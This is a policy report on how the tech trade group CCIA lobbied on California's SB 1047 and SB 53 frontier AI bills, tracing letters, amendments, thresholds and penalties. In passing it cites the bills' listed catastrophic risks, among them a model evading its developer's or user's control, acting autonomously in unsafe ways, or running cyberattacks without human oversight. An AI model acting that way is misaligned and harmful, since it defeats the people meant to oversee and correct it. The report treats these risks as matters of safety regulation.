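# The Computer & Communications Industry Association on California's SB 53 and later frontier AI bills

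## CCIA and California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a trade association of technology and communications companies, founded in 1972 and based in Washington, DC. It lobbies lawmakers in the US Congress, the states, the European Union and the United Kingdom, challenges laws in court and publishes economic research. Several large AI developers belong to it. Google, Amazon and Apple hold seats on its board, according to CCIA's *Board of Directors & Executives*, and CCIA's *Utah Complaint* (2026), a February court filing, lists all three as members. Deseret News (2026) reported in April that CCIA also represents Meta.

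In 2025 CCIA opposed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a California law that requires the largest AI developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. Its formal position in July was "oppose unless amended", which in the California legislature means that a group opposes a bill as written but names changes that could end its opposition. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law* that CCIA later called on Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill. Newsom signed it on 29 September.

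The argument had started the year before, over a stricter bill called SB 1047. Both SB 1047 and SB 53 determine which AI models they cover mainly by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Lawmakers use this number as a rough measure of how capable the model will be. SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and SB 1047 used the same figure for its "covered models". Many companies never train models on that scale. They are downstream developers, which modify models that others trained or build products on them. CCIA's case against SB 1047 was largely about who should be held responsible for the harm when a downstream developer or user does something dangerous with a model.

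### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 and amended it repeatedly over the following months. The versions differ enough that an objection to one may not apply to another.

The March text required a developer to consider, before training a model, whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, the developer had to reasonably rule out that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and an allowance for changes others might make after training. One such capability was giving significant help towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, even if it would appear only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) to bring it out. Amendments on 30 April replaced the determination with an optional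 "limited duty exemption" based on much the same test.

The bill that reached Newsom at the end of August had a different structure. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the successor bill, summarizes its provisions. Developers would have had to put comprehensive safety and security protocols in place before training, and to be able to shut a model down. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to third-party audits. The bill would have prohibited releasing or using a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and would have created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee the field.

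SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out large computing clusters to collect identifying information from prospective customers and judge whether a customer meant to use the cluster for a covered model. Amazon and Google both run cloud businesses of this kind, so CCIA had members on both sides of these rentals.

### CCIA's objections

CCIA argued against SB 1047 mostly alongside other groups. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) organised a coalition against the bill, and its policy advocate Ronak Daylami signed the coalition's letters on behalf of the other groups. CCIA joined three of these letters. CalChamber (2024) sent the first, dated 26 March 2024, to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The second, dated 8 May, was addressed to the Senate Appropriations Committee, and the Software and Information Industry Association, SIIA (2024), published it. The third, dated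 6 September, was a request for a veto. The coalition grew from eight organisations to ten and then fourteen. Its position in the March and May letters was "oppose", without the "unless amended" that was added the next year.

The association also spoke once in its own name, on 29 August 2024, after both chambers had passed the bill. CCIA (2024) objected mainly that SB 1047 held developers responsible for unforeseen uses of their technology, when the law should pursue the people who misuse it. Khara Boender, its state policy director, called the bill's goals "well-intentioned, but poorly informed and ill-executed". Boender added that the liability would disrupt American AI development while US companies were competing with foreign ones, and that the bill regulated the technology instead of the harms. CCIA said it supported voluntary measures from the White House and the National Institute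 of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal body that writes technical standards.

The coalition set out the liability argument at more length in CalChamber's *CA SB 1047 Veto Request Coalition* (2024). It wrote that if a third party fine-tuned a model on data about biological or nuclear weapons that the original developer had left out, the bill would hold the original developer responsible for the result, perhaps decades later. The coalition compared this to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever build an unreasonably dangerous car around the engine, and then holding the designer automatically liable for the car.

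That comparison goes too far. The same letter acknowledges that the bill's standard was "reasonable care", and the Assembly committee's summary likewise refers to reasonable safeguards and unreasonable risks. A developer who had taken reasonable care would not be automatically liable for what a stranger later did with its model. The signatories had a stronger point when they asked how anyone would apply the standard. It was unclear whether a developer could ever reasonably release a model if it could not rule out catastrophic misuse. This matters most for developers who publish a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download, since they can neither monitor nor recall the copies. A court would have had to settle the question, and companies would have had to make release decisions before then.

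In March the coalition had made a more drastic claim, that the bill would stop frontier training altogether. The signatories reasoned that a developer needs to train a model to test it, but could not start training until it had determined that the model was safe. CalChamber called this a "catch-22". The claim is hard to reconcile with the coalition's letter of six weeks later, in which the signatories explained that a developer who could not make the determination faced further requirements, such as being able to shut the model down promptly. Such a developer could therefore train if it met those requirements. The coalition did not repeat the catch-22 argument in its May letter, and complained instead that the new exemption was the old determination under another name.

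The signatories objected to the compute threshold in all three letters. They argued that such a threshold treats size as if it were risk, so it covers large models from responsible companies and misses small, dangerous ones. In the spring, they also predicted that the figure would be obsolete within a year. The first point has some merit, because compute is only a proxy for risk. But the coalition did not ask the legislature in any of the letters to cover small models as well, which would be the natural remedy for a law that is too narrow.

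Other complaints concerned drafting, and a later bill could in principle fix them:

- **Incident reports.** Developers had to report an "AI safety incident", which included a model "autonomously engaging in a sustained sequence of unsafe behavior". The bill left "unsafe" undefined. The coalition added that developers of open models could not report on incidents without monitoring every downstream use.
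- **Whistleblowers.** The April amendments gave employees an anonymous internal channel for raising concerns, with monthly updates on what the company had done. SIIA and the other signatories objected that the updates had no end date, even once the company had dealt with the problem.
- **Confidential information.** The signatories wanted developers to keep safety documents in-house, because files held by the state might leak.
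- **Penalties.** In the spring texts a first violation could cost up to 10 per cent of what the model had cost to develop, excluding labour, and a later one up to 30 per cent. For a model with $100 million in such costs, that comes to $10 million and $30 million. A court could also order the deletion of a model, and developers had to certify their safety determinations under penalty of perjury.

These objections reflected the coalition's view that California should let the federal government finish its own work on AI safety. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required developers of models that posed serious national security risks to notify the federal government and share their safety test results, and NIST was writing guidelines for testing. In the September letter, the signatories rejected Wiener's argument that Congress had failed to act on social media and data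 privacy and that California could not count on it to act on AI. They replied that the federal government was already acting on AI. Supporters also maintained that the bill would affect only the largest companies. The coalition answered that start-ups and academic researchers build on the big models and would lose access if developers stopped sharing them.

In its veto request, the coalition told Newsom that it would support a California executive order, or a bill the following year, in the spirit of the federal order and the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made to the White House. It suggested that either one might build on standards from the federal AI Safety Institute. CCIA signed the request in September 2024, four months before SB 53 was introduced.

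### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Two of his reasons are close to the coalition's. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that by focusing only on the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large system.

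Newsom differed from the industry groups on other points. His message does not mention developers' liability for downstream misuse, the main subject of CCIA's own statement. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols. He also rejected the argument that the matter should be left to the federal government, writing that "a California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. He asked for a law based on evidence about where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

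Supporters of regulation reply that waiting for such evidence carries its own risk. The Assembly committee later quoted the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on this dilemma. Early rules based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but a government that waits for strong evidence may find that capabilities have jumped and it is too late for precautions. Newsom did not specify in his veto message how much evidence would be enough. Despite his earlier doubts about compute thresholds, he signed SB 53 exactly one year after the veto, with a threshold of 10^26 operations and much lighter duties than those in SB 1047.

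### The Working Group and the first version of SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of researchers, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to propose a better-founded approach. Lima-Strong summarised the group's final report, published in June 2025, as a call for "targeted interventions" that weigh the technology's benefits against its material harms. The group put transparency first, recommending that the state learn, and let the public learn, how developers test their models and what they do about the risks they find.

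The group also recommended third-party evaluation, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting incidents. SB 1047 had a counterpart to each, and CCIA had signed objections to the bill's whistleblower and incident-reporting provisions. When industry groups later cited the report against SB 53, they relied on its caution about using a developer's size to decide whether it is covered, and made little use of these three recommendations. Wiener and his allies in the Assembly did use them. The committee's staff, for example, cited the group's support for third-party assessment when proposing to add audits to SB 53.

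Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025, before the group had finished its report, and said he was following its work closely. The bill initially had two parts, protection for employees of AI developers who report serious risks and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. SB 1047 had included versions of both. CalCompute, preferably based within the University of California, was to give researchers computing power they could not otherwise afford. By July, the plan was for a 14-member consortium to design it and report to the legislature by the start of 2027. The cluster would be built only if the legislature also funded it.

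This version did not require safety protocols, transparency reports or the reporting of incidents to the state, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0. CCIA is not known to have taken a position on it. The association's first known intervention on SB 53 was an "oppose unless amended" letter in July 2025, the same month Wiener rewrote the bill to follow the Working Group's report.

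## What CCIA asked to change in SB 53 in July 2025, and what was changed

On 8 July 2025 Wiener rewrote SB 53 as a transparency law for the developers of the largest AI models. CCIA and its allies sent a letter of objections four days later. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a dated history of the bill, lists three more rounds of amendments, on 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. Newsom signed the 5 September text unchanged, so comparing it with the July letter shows how much of what CCIA wanted ended up in the law.

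### The 8 July text

The rewritten bill applied to "large developers", which it defined as anyone who had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of revenue. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. A company that passed this threshold once also had duties for its other foundation models, including those it trained with far less compute.

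The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill's requirements in its July analysis. A large developer had to publish a safety and security protocol describing "in specific detail" how it tested for catastrophic risks, what it did to reduce them, whether outsiders could reproduce its assessments, and how it protected unreleased model weights. It had to publish a transparency report with each new foundation model, giving the results of its risk assessments. If the release would pose a catastrophic risk, the developer also had to explain why it was going ahead. It had to publish its assessments of the risks from using models internally and report critical safety incidents to the state Attorney General within 15 days. The bill prohibited materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It left the size of the penalty blank.

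None of this required developers to meet a particular safety standard. Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, argued that the duties were minimal compared with what large companies were already doing voluntarily.

The bill defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model would contribute, through a "dangerous capability", to killing or seriously injuring more than 100 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. It listed four dangerous capabilities: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; conducting or assisting in a cyberattack; committing serious crimes with little human intervention; and evading the control of the developer or user.

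### The letter of 12 July

The committee printed the coalition's letter and credited it to CalChamber and "other technology trade organizations", which included CCIA. The committee listed CCIA, CalChamber, the technology trade group TechNet and the Insights Association as opposed unless amended, and in September CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet referred to "our July 12th letter". The letter's tone was friendlier than in 2024. The signatories called it their initial views and expected that amendments could resolve their concerns.

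They objected mainly to the bill's scope. It was supposed to regulate frontier AI but did not define a frontier model, and it left developers to justify excluding their harmless models. At a committee hearing on 16 July, TechNet's Robert Boykin warned that the bill could regulate small, low-risk tools simply because a large developer had made them. CCIA's Aodhan Downey then aligned the association with TechNet and CalChamber in a single sentence, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

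The coalition also called the risk definitions vague and overlapping. It pointed out that ordinary software can already "assist in a cyberattack", and asked the legislature to focus on the risks that advanced AI adds beyond those of existing technology. The Working Group had recommended this "marginal risk" approach.

On disclosure, the signatories compared publishing a developer's cybersecurity practices to a bank posting its camera locations and guard routines online. The comparison leaves out the redaction clause in the 8 July text, which already let developers make the redactions needed to protect cybersecurity, trade secrets, public safety or national security. The signatories were more persuasive when they warned that a developer might feel bound to a mitigation it had described in detail even after finding a better one. But the bill let developers change their protocols if they published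 the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Under the bill, the Attorney General could redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027, but could not bring in smaller developers without new legislation. The coalition objected that this limit ignored evidence about risky small developers, but also that the Attorney General would have "unfettered or unchecked authority" over who was covered. It suggested that the law could instead adapt to new technology by having a legislative committee review the definition every year, or by anticipating national or international benchmarks for model capabilities.

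### The July amendments added duties

The first changes after the letter mostly went against CCIA's requests. On 16 July Wiener accepted committee amendments that, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025), added requirements "despite renewed tech objections". The amended bill required developers to publish the capability thresholds they used to identify dangerous models, to report to the state the first time a model reached one, and to alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The committee also lowered the casualty threshold for a catastrophic risk from 100 people to 50.

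Another amendment limited "large developers" to companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue. The committee wanted to spare start-ups, and noted that the AI developer Anthropic had recently proposed the same figure. The coalition wanted coverage to depend on a model's risk, not its developer's size. The amendment moved the bill further from that goal, since two companies with equally capable models could now have different duties.

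The most contested addition was an annual independent audit, starting in 2030. CalChamber's Ronak Daylami told the hearing that nobody understood the technology better than its developers, and that "a cottage industry for auditing" would not improve safety. The committee replied in its analysis that a teacher would not let students grade their own exams. Daylami's argument is weaker than it sounds, because checking whether a company had followed its own protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to check, takes less inside knowledge than judging whether a model is safe. The Business Software Alliance (2025), another trade group, argued more convincingly in a letter of 21 August that there were no agreed professional standards for auditing AI and few established ways to choose a competent auditor. The committee had foreseen this problem and chose the 2030 start date to give an auditing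 market time to develop.

The amended bill partly granted one of the coalition's requests, for a right to cure. The coalition had asked that companies get at least 60 days to fix a violation before the state penalises them. The bill allowed 30 days, but only for a first violation that was unknowing and created no material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.

The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the 2 September text no longer listed the audits among the bill's provisions, and the revenue threshold had risen to $500 million. The Attorney General could still redefine who was covered, but the amendments of 5 September removed that power and made most of the changes the coalition wanted.

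### The 5 September text

The table sets the coalition's main requests beside the final wording in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Request in the July letter | 5 September text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Define "frontier model" | A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Largely met |
| Use fewer overlapping risk terms | "Dangerous capability" becomes part of "catastrophic risk"; "critical safety incident" remains | Largely met |
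| Resolve the conflict between "single incident" and "scheme, or course of conduct" | Single incident only | Met |
| Exclude public information, federal operations and non-material contributions | An exclusion for each | Met |
| Do not let the Attorney General redefine coverage unchecked | The Department of Technology makes recommendations and the legislature decides | Met |
| Accept model cards in place of new transparency reports | The report remains, but a system card or model card can serve as one | Largely met |
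| Do not define contractors as employees | Whistleblower chapter protects employees only | Met, and more |
| Require less detailed disclosure | Developers describe their "approach" to ten subjects | Partly met |
| Penalise false statements only if intentional or reckless | Exception for statements that were in good faith and reasonable | Partly met |
| Allow flexible deadlines for incident reports | 15 days, with the option of amending a report later | Partly met |
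| Grant a right to cure of at least 60 days | None | Not met |
| Allow redaction of other confidential or proprietary information | Same grounds for redaction as in July | Not met |
| State that developers are not responsible for models others have modified | No such statement | Not met |
| Base coverage on model risk, not developer size | Main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Moved the other way |

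The new definition of a frontier model addressed Boykin's complaint. Under the July wording, a company that had trained one model above the compute threshold needed a transparency report for every later foundation model it released. Under the September wording, it needs one only for new or substantially modified models that are themselves above the threshold. The definition still depends on compute, which the coalition had called a flawed proxy for risk. The bill also gained a second tier, for frontier developers below the revenue threshold. They do not have to publish a safety framework, but they must report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its release date and intended uses.

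The change to "catastrophic risk" is probably the most consequential. The July definition covered cyberattacks that a model could "conduct or assist in", if they caused the required amount of harm. The September definition covers only cyberattacks that the model carries out itself, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Suppose a criminal group uses a model to help plan an attack on a power grid, directs each step itself and causes $2 billion in damage. The risk of such an attack fell within the July definition, but would generally fall outside the one Newsom signed. The rule for weapons is different, and expert-level help with a biological weapon still counts however closely a human directs the work. The single-incident test narrows the definition further. A long fraud campaign that took $10 million from each of 200 companies could have qualified in July as a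 "scheme, or course of conduct", but would now have to count as one incident to qualify.

Three exclusions were also added to the definition: information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

On disclosure, the legislature replaced the safety and security protocol with a frontier AI framework. A large frontier developer must describe how it "approaches" subjects such as testing, mitigation and cybersecurity, but no longer has to do so "in specific detail" or say whether outsiders could reproduce its assessments. Its transparency reports need only summarise its risk assessments, their results, the role of third parties and the other steps it took under the framework. This is close to the coalition's request for a high-level summary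 of evaluations and any third-party involvement. The bill became firmer in one respect, as it now explicitly requires a developer to comply with its own framework and allows a penalty if it does not.

Removing the Attorney General's power to redefine coverage made the law slower to adapt. From 2027 the Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions each year, but only a new statute can change them. The committee had supported the original power because training is becoming more efficient, so a dangerous model may in future take fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The Working Group had also asked for ways to update thresholds. The coalition's preference for leaving such an important decision to elected legislators is reasonable, but it is in tension with its warning that a compute threshold could quickly become obsolete.

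The legislature went further than the coalition had asked by leaving contractors out of the bill's protections. The signatories had worried that calling contractors "employees" could lead to misclassification problems, and suggested the term "covered person", which would have protected both employees and contractors. The final text protects only "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its September analysis that this excludes auditors and red-teamers (outside specialists who probe models for dangerous behaviour).

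The legislature also narrowed what counts as a critical safety incident. The July version of the bill included any unauthorised access to a model's weights, while the September version included only access that resulted in death or bodily injury. A developer would therefore not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights on that ground until someone was hurt as a result.

The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, but penalties for small violations may now be higher. The July amendments reserved the $10 million maximum for repeated, knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe. They capped the penalty for an unknowing and harmless violation, such as publishing a document late, at $10,000. The September text replaced these tiers with a single maximum of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity, and dropped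 the 30-day right to cure. The change raised the legal maximum a hundredfold for the paperwork errors that most concerned the coalition, although a court is unlikely to impose anything near $1 million for a late document.

### How much influence the letter had

The committee wrote in September that the bill had become narrower "to address opposition concerns". It did not name the opponents, who included groups outside CCIA's coalition. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that opposed the bill outright, also called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and wanted coverage to depend on capabilities and uses. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected to the audits, the risk definitions and the detailed protocols. The Alliance was also more specific than the coalition about incident reports, giving the example of an employee who gains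 access to model weights through a clerical error and changes nothing. That incident would have been reportable under the July wording but is not under the September wording.

Some changes match the coalition's letter more closely than these other objections. The signatories had listed six things that a focused protocol should leave out: blackmail, theft by deception, "federation operation" (presumably a slip for federal operations), publicly available data, non-material contribution and cyber threats. Three of the six became the three exclusions in the final definition. The acceptance of model cards also closely matches the letter. Neither the Business Software Alliance nor Chamber of Progress asked for these changes in its letter. These changes are the best evidence that someone drafting the amendments had the coalition's list, although individual companies may have made the same requests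 in private.

The bill also changed in September in ways the coalition had not requested in its July letter. The final version overrides new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and it does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage.

Newsom's office probably influenced the changes to SB 53 at least as much as any trade group did. Newsom had already vetoed SB 1047, so his office had more power to obtain changes than a trade association had. In July Wiener told the committee that, after that veto, he needed to be sure the administration was "on board". Assemblymember Jacqui Irwin, who had not voted for SB 1047, urged him to settle his differences with the opposition and make sure the governor could support the bill. In September, according to CalMatters' transcript of the second hearing, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer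 Protection* (2025), Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said that the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and with stakeholders.

CCIA's part is even harder to isolate. The association is not known to have sent a separate letter on SB 53 that summer, and at the September hearing its representative, Naomi Padron, again did little more than endorse what CalChamber and TechNet had said. Any credit for the amendments therefore belongs to the CalChamber-led coalition rather than to CCIA alone.

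## The objections that remained when SB 53 passed and was signed

CalChamber, CCIA and TechNet wrote to the legislature again after the amendments of 5 September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the staff analysis for a hearing on 11 September, quotes their joint letter at length. The three groups acknowledged "meaningful improvements" but remained opposed unless amended. They relied heavily on the Working Group's report and argued that the bill could be "better aligned" with it. This argument was well chosen, because Newsom had convened that group and would decide whether the bill became law.

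### Developer size

The signatories first argued that SB 53 should cover developers according to the risk of their models, not their revenue. They said the bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations "only if" the developer had at least $500 million in annual revenue. They concluded that it would miss small companies with dangerous models, and gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

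They quoted the Working Group accurately. The group had called generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable", partly because small companies can build influential and risky models, and partly because a size test can catch large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The worry about other industries does not apply to SB 53, because revenue matters only once a company has started training a model above the compute threshold. A bank with billions in revenue has no duties under the law if it only builds a customer service tool on someone else's model.

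The letter's concern about small companies was valid but overstated. Frontier developers below the revenue line still have the second tier's lighter reporting duties, and they must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or punish whistleblowers. The signatories could have made a stronger point about enforcement. In the text the California Legislature passed, the civil penalty of up to $1 million applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law, but the law sets no civil penalty for it.

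The legislature accepted part of the objection in the law's findings, where it wrote that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that new legislation may then be needed. Supporters defended the revenue threshold as a way to protect competition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* that the bill struck a good balance partly because it distinguished between large and small companies. He added that Anthropic did not want to hold back competitors or be accused of doing so. CCIA's largest members had little to lose from the change CCIA wanted, because dropping the revenue test would have left their duties the same while giving smaller competitors new ones.

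### DeepSeek and the compute threshold

DeepSeek is a good example of a smaller company with a capable model. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, DeepSeek-V3 matched or exceeded leading closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. But DeepSeek-V3 would have fallen outside SB 53 for a reason other than the revenue test.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of a word. About two of the six go on computing the model's output and four on working out how to adjust the parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion of them are active for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the estimate is:

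6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is about a thirtieth of SB 53's threshold. Even if all 671 billion parameters had been active for every token, the total would have been about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is still below the threshold. The later stages of training added little. At the 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens that DeepSeek reported, the main training run took about 2.66 million of the 2.79 million total GPU-hours. DeepSeek later applied more reinforcement learning to the V3 base model to produce R1, its best-known reasoning model. For R1 to cross the threshold, that extra training would have had to use about 29 times as much compute as the main V3 run.

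Even without the revenue test, SB 53 would therefore not have covered DeepSeek's models. To cover them, the legislature would have needed a much lower compute threshold or a different measure. The European Union's AI Act, which the Working Group discussed, presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and V3 falls below that figure too. But EU regulators can also consider other evidence, such as capability tests and the number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to risky models that the threshold misses. A similar power might have let California cover DeepSeek. In July, however, the coalition had objected to letting the Attorney General adjust who was covered.

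The coalition had a better argument in July, when it called compute a flawed proxy for risk. DeepSeek-V3, for example, performed as well as leading closed models of its time with about a thirtieth of the compute that would have brought it under SB 53. The committee's staff wrote in September that progress came mostly from scaling up resources, so the frontier models at any time would generally be those trained with the most compute. They also acknowledged that compute alone might not remain the best proxy.

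By late 2026, two leading developers were discussing a different measure, pretraining loss, which indicates how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies pace their work with limits based partly on this measure. Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss reflects what a model has learned, not only the resources that went into it, but Kaplan cautioned that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, it does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

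SB 53 counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A figure for pretraining alone could therefore understate the legal total, which matters more as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

If a highly capable model falls below the threshold, its developer would not have to give California a transparency report for it, even after training other models above the threshold. The law would encourage but not require the developer to report a critical safety incident involving the model. Only the law's whistleblower chapter covers dangers from a frontier developer's foundation models below the threshold. The legislature dropped the July requirement for transparency reports on such models, which made the law depend more heavily on the measure that the coalition distrusted.

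Anthropic (2025) acknowledged this risk when it endorsed the bill. It called the threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it might miss some powerful models.

### Models that others modify

The signatories also wanted the bill to state that a frontier developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. This request was what remained of CCIA's main objection to SB 1047, but the issue mattered much less under SB 53, which does not make a developer liable for harm that someone else causes with its model. Its civil penalties apply to developers that fail to publish or send a required document, make a misleading statement, fail to report an incident or violate their own safety framework.

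SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", but it does not settle whether a copy still counts as the developer's model after someone else has downloaded and retrained it. The problem is mild in practice, because the reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the incident. A developer that publishes its weights therefore does not break the rule merely because it cannot monitor every copy.

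The proposed amendment would have left nobody required to report incidents involving some modified models. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train a frontier model itself. A downstream developer that cheaply strips the safeguards out of an existing model would not meet that definition, and the amendment would have ended the original developer's duties towards the modified model. The signatories were right that the bill paid little attention to downstream developers, but they asked only to end the original developer's duties and proposed none for the company that made the changes.

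### Confidential summaries and redactions

Under the September amendments, developers no longer have to publish their assessments of the risks of using models internally, for example to write code or do research before release. Large frontier developers must instead send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months. The signatories called this schedule unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries.

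They claimed the Working Group's support on this point, but the passage they quoted is about a different kind of disclosure. The group advised that general information about risks can be public, while specific vulnerabilities need careful handling, with advance notice to those who can fix them "prior to broader disclosure". The summaries are not public. The law exempts them from the California Public Records Act and requires the Office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know. It expressly permits the state to share incident and whistleblower reports with other agencies, but gives no such express permission for the summaries. Elsewhere, the group wrote that oversight was critical for "internal testing and safety controls" as well as for a model's external outputs.

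The timetable is also more flexible than the letter suggested, since a developer can propose "another reasonable schedule" in writing. The risk of theft is real, because an exemption from public records law does not stop hackers. But a summary can leave out the technical details most useful to an attacker, and the state can hardly oversee the internal use of powerful models without information about it.

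The coalition made a related complaint about published documents. A developer that redacts something must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the full version for five years. The signatories thought it would be better not to require disclosure of confidential information at all. For a company that redacts honestly, the rule adds little except paperwork. It is useful when a company redacts dishonestly, because without a stated reason, a reader could not distinguish a trade secret from an embarrassing test result.

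### Whistleblowers

California already protects employees who report unsafe working conditions or violations of the law. The signatories argued that these protections also covered AI, and that special rules for one industry would cause confusion. They added that existing law sets a clear standard because it is tied to illegal conduct.

This last point is also the main argument for the new rules. The Working Group had noted that a company may do something dangerous, and even break its own safety policy, without breaking any law. SB 53 closes part of that gap by making it a violation for a large developer to ignore its own framework. The whistleblower chapter covers another part by letting an employee responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has complied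 with every rule.

The signatories objected that this phrase was too subjective. That seems inconsistent, because in the same letter they cited federal protection with nearly identical wording, for employees who report "substantial and specific dangers," as evidence that existing law was adequate.

They were right, though, that the bill gives AI companies extra obligations. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. These duties are substantial, but they protect a small group of employees, and the rest must still rely on the general law.

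### Penalties and deadlines

The signatories wrote that SB 53 "imposes a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error". The $1 million figure is the maximum, and the law ties the amount to the severity of the violation. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, and must do so in court. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of that revenue, although penalties for several violations could add up.

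In the letter, the signatories objected less strongly to the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. They conceded that the period might be reasonable, but wanted flexibility because a company may not know all the facts by then. The law requires a report to give only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether internal use was involved. The developer can amend it later.

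The request for a 60-day right to cure had more merit. If a company publishes a document late or leaves out a required item, letting it correct the mistake before the state seeks a penalty does little harm. The bill had included a limited right of this kind in July. But the coalition did not limit its request to such mistakes. For incident reports, a cure period could have turned a 15-day deadline into one of 75 days or more. A proposal limited to harmless errors in published documents would have been easier to defend.

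### Anthropic's support and the position of other companies

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three days after the final amendments. It argued that the bill would write into law what it and other leading developers, such as Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, already did. It said that if these practices stayed voluntary, competition could tempt companies to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes, and that a legal requirement would prevent a company from gaining an advantage that way.

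Anthropic had an interest in this outcome, because a company that already publishes detailed safety documents loses little when its rivals must do the same. That does not make its argument wrong, and the argument is awkward for CCIA because Google, a CCIA member, was among the companies that Anthropic said were already doing much of what the bill required. Anthropic shared the industry's preference for federal rules over a patchwork of state laws, but wrote that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It also wanted later rules to require more detail about tests and mitigations, and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules. The coalition had pushed for less detail and had objected to the Attorney General's power to redefine coverage.

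After Newsom signed the bill, Meta, which CCIA also represents, called it "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, according to KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. Lima-Strong reported that OpenAI welcomed "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". The law offers such a path for incident reports, since the Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal standard that is at least as strict and let developers follow it instead. Both companies sounded more positive than the trade groups, although neither had openly championed the bill, and approving a law after it is signed is easier for a company than supporting it beforehand.

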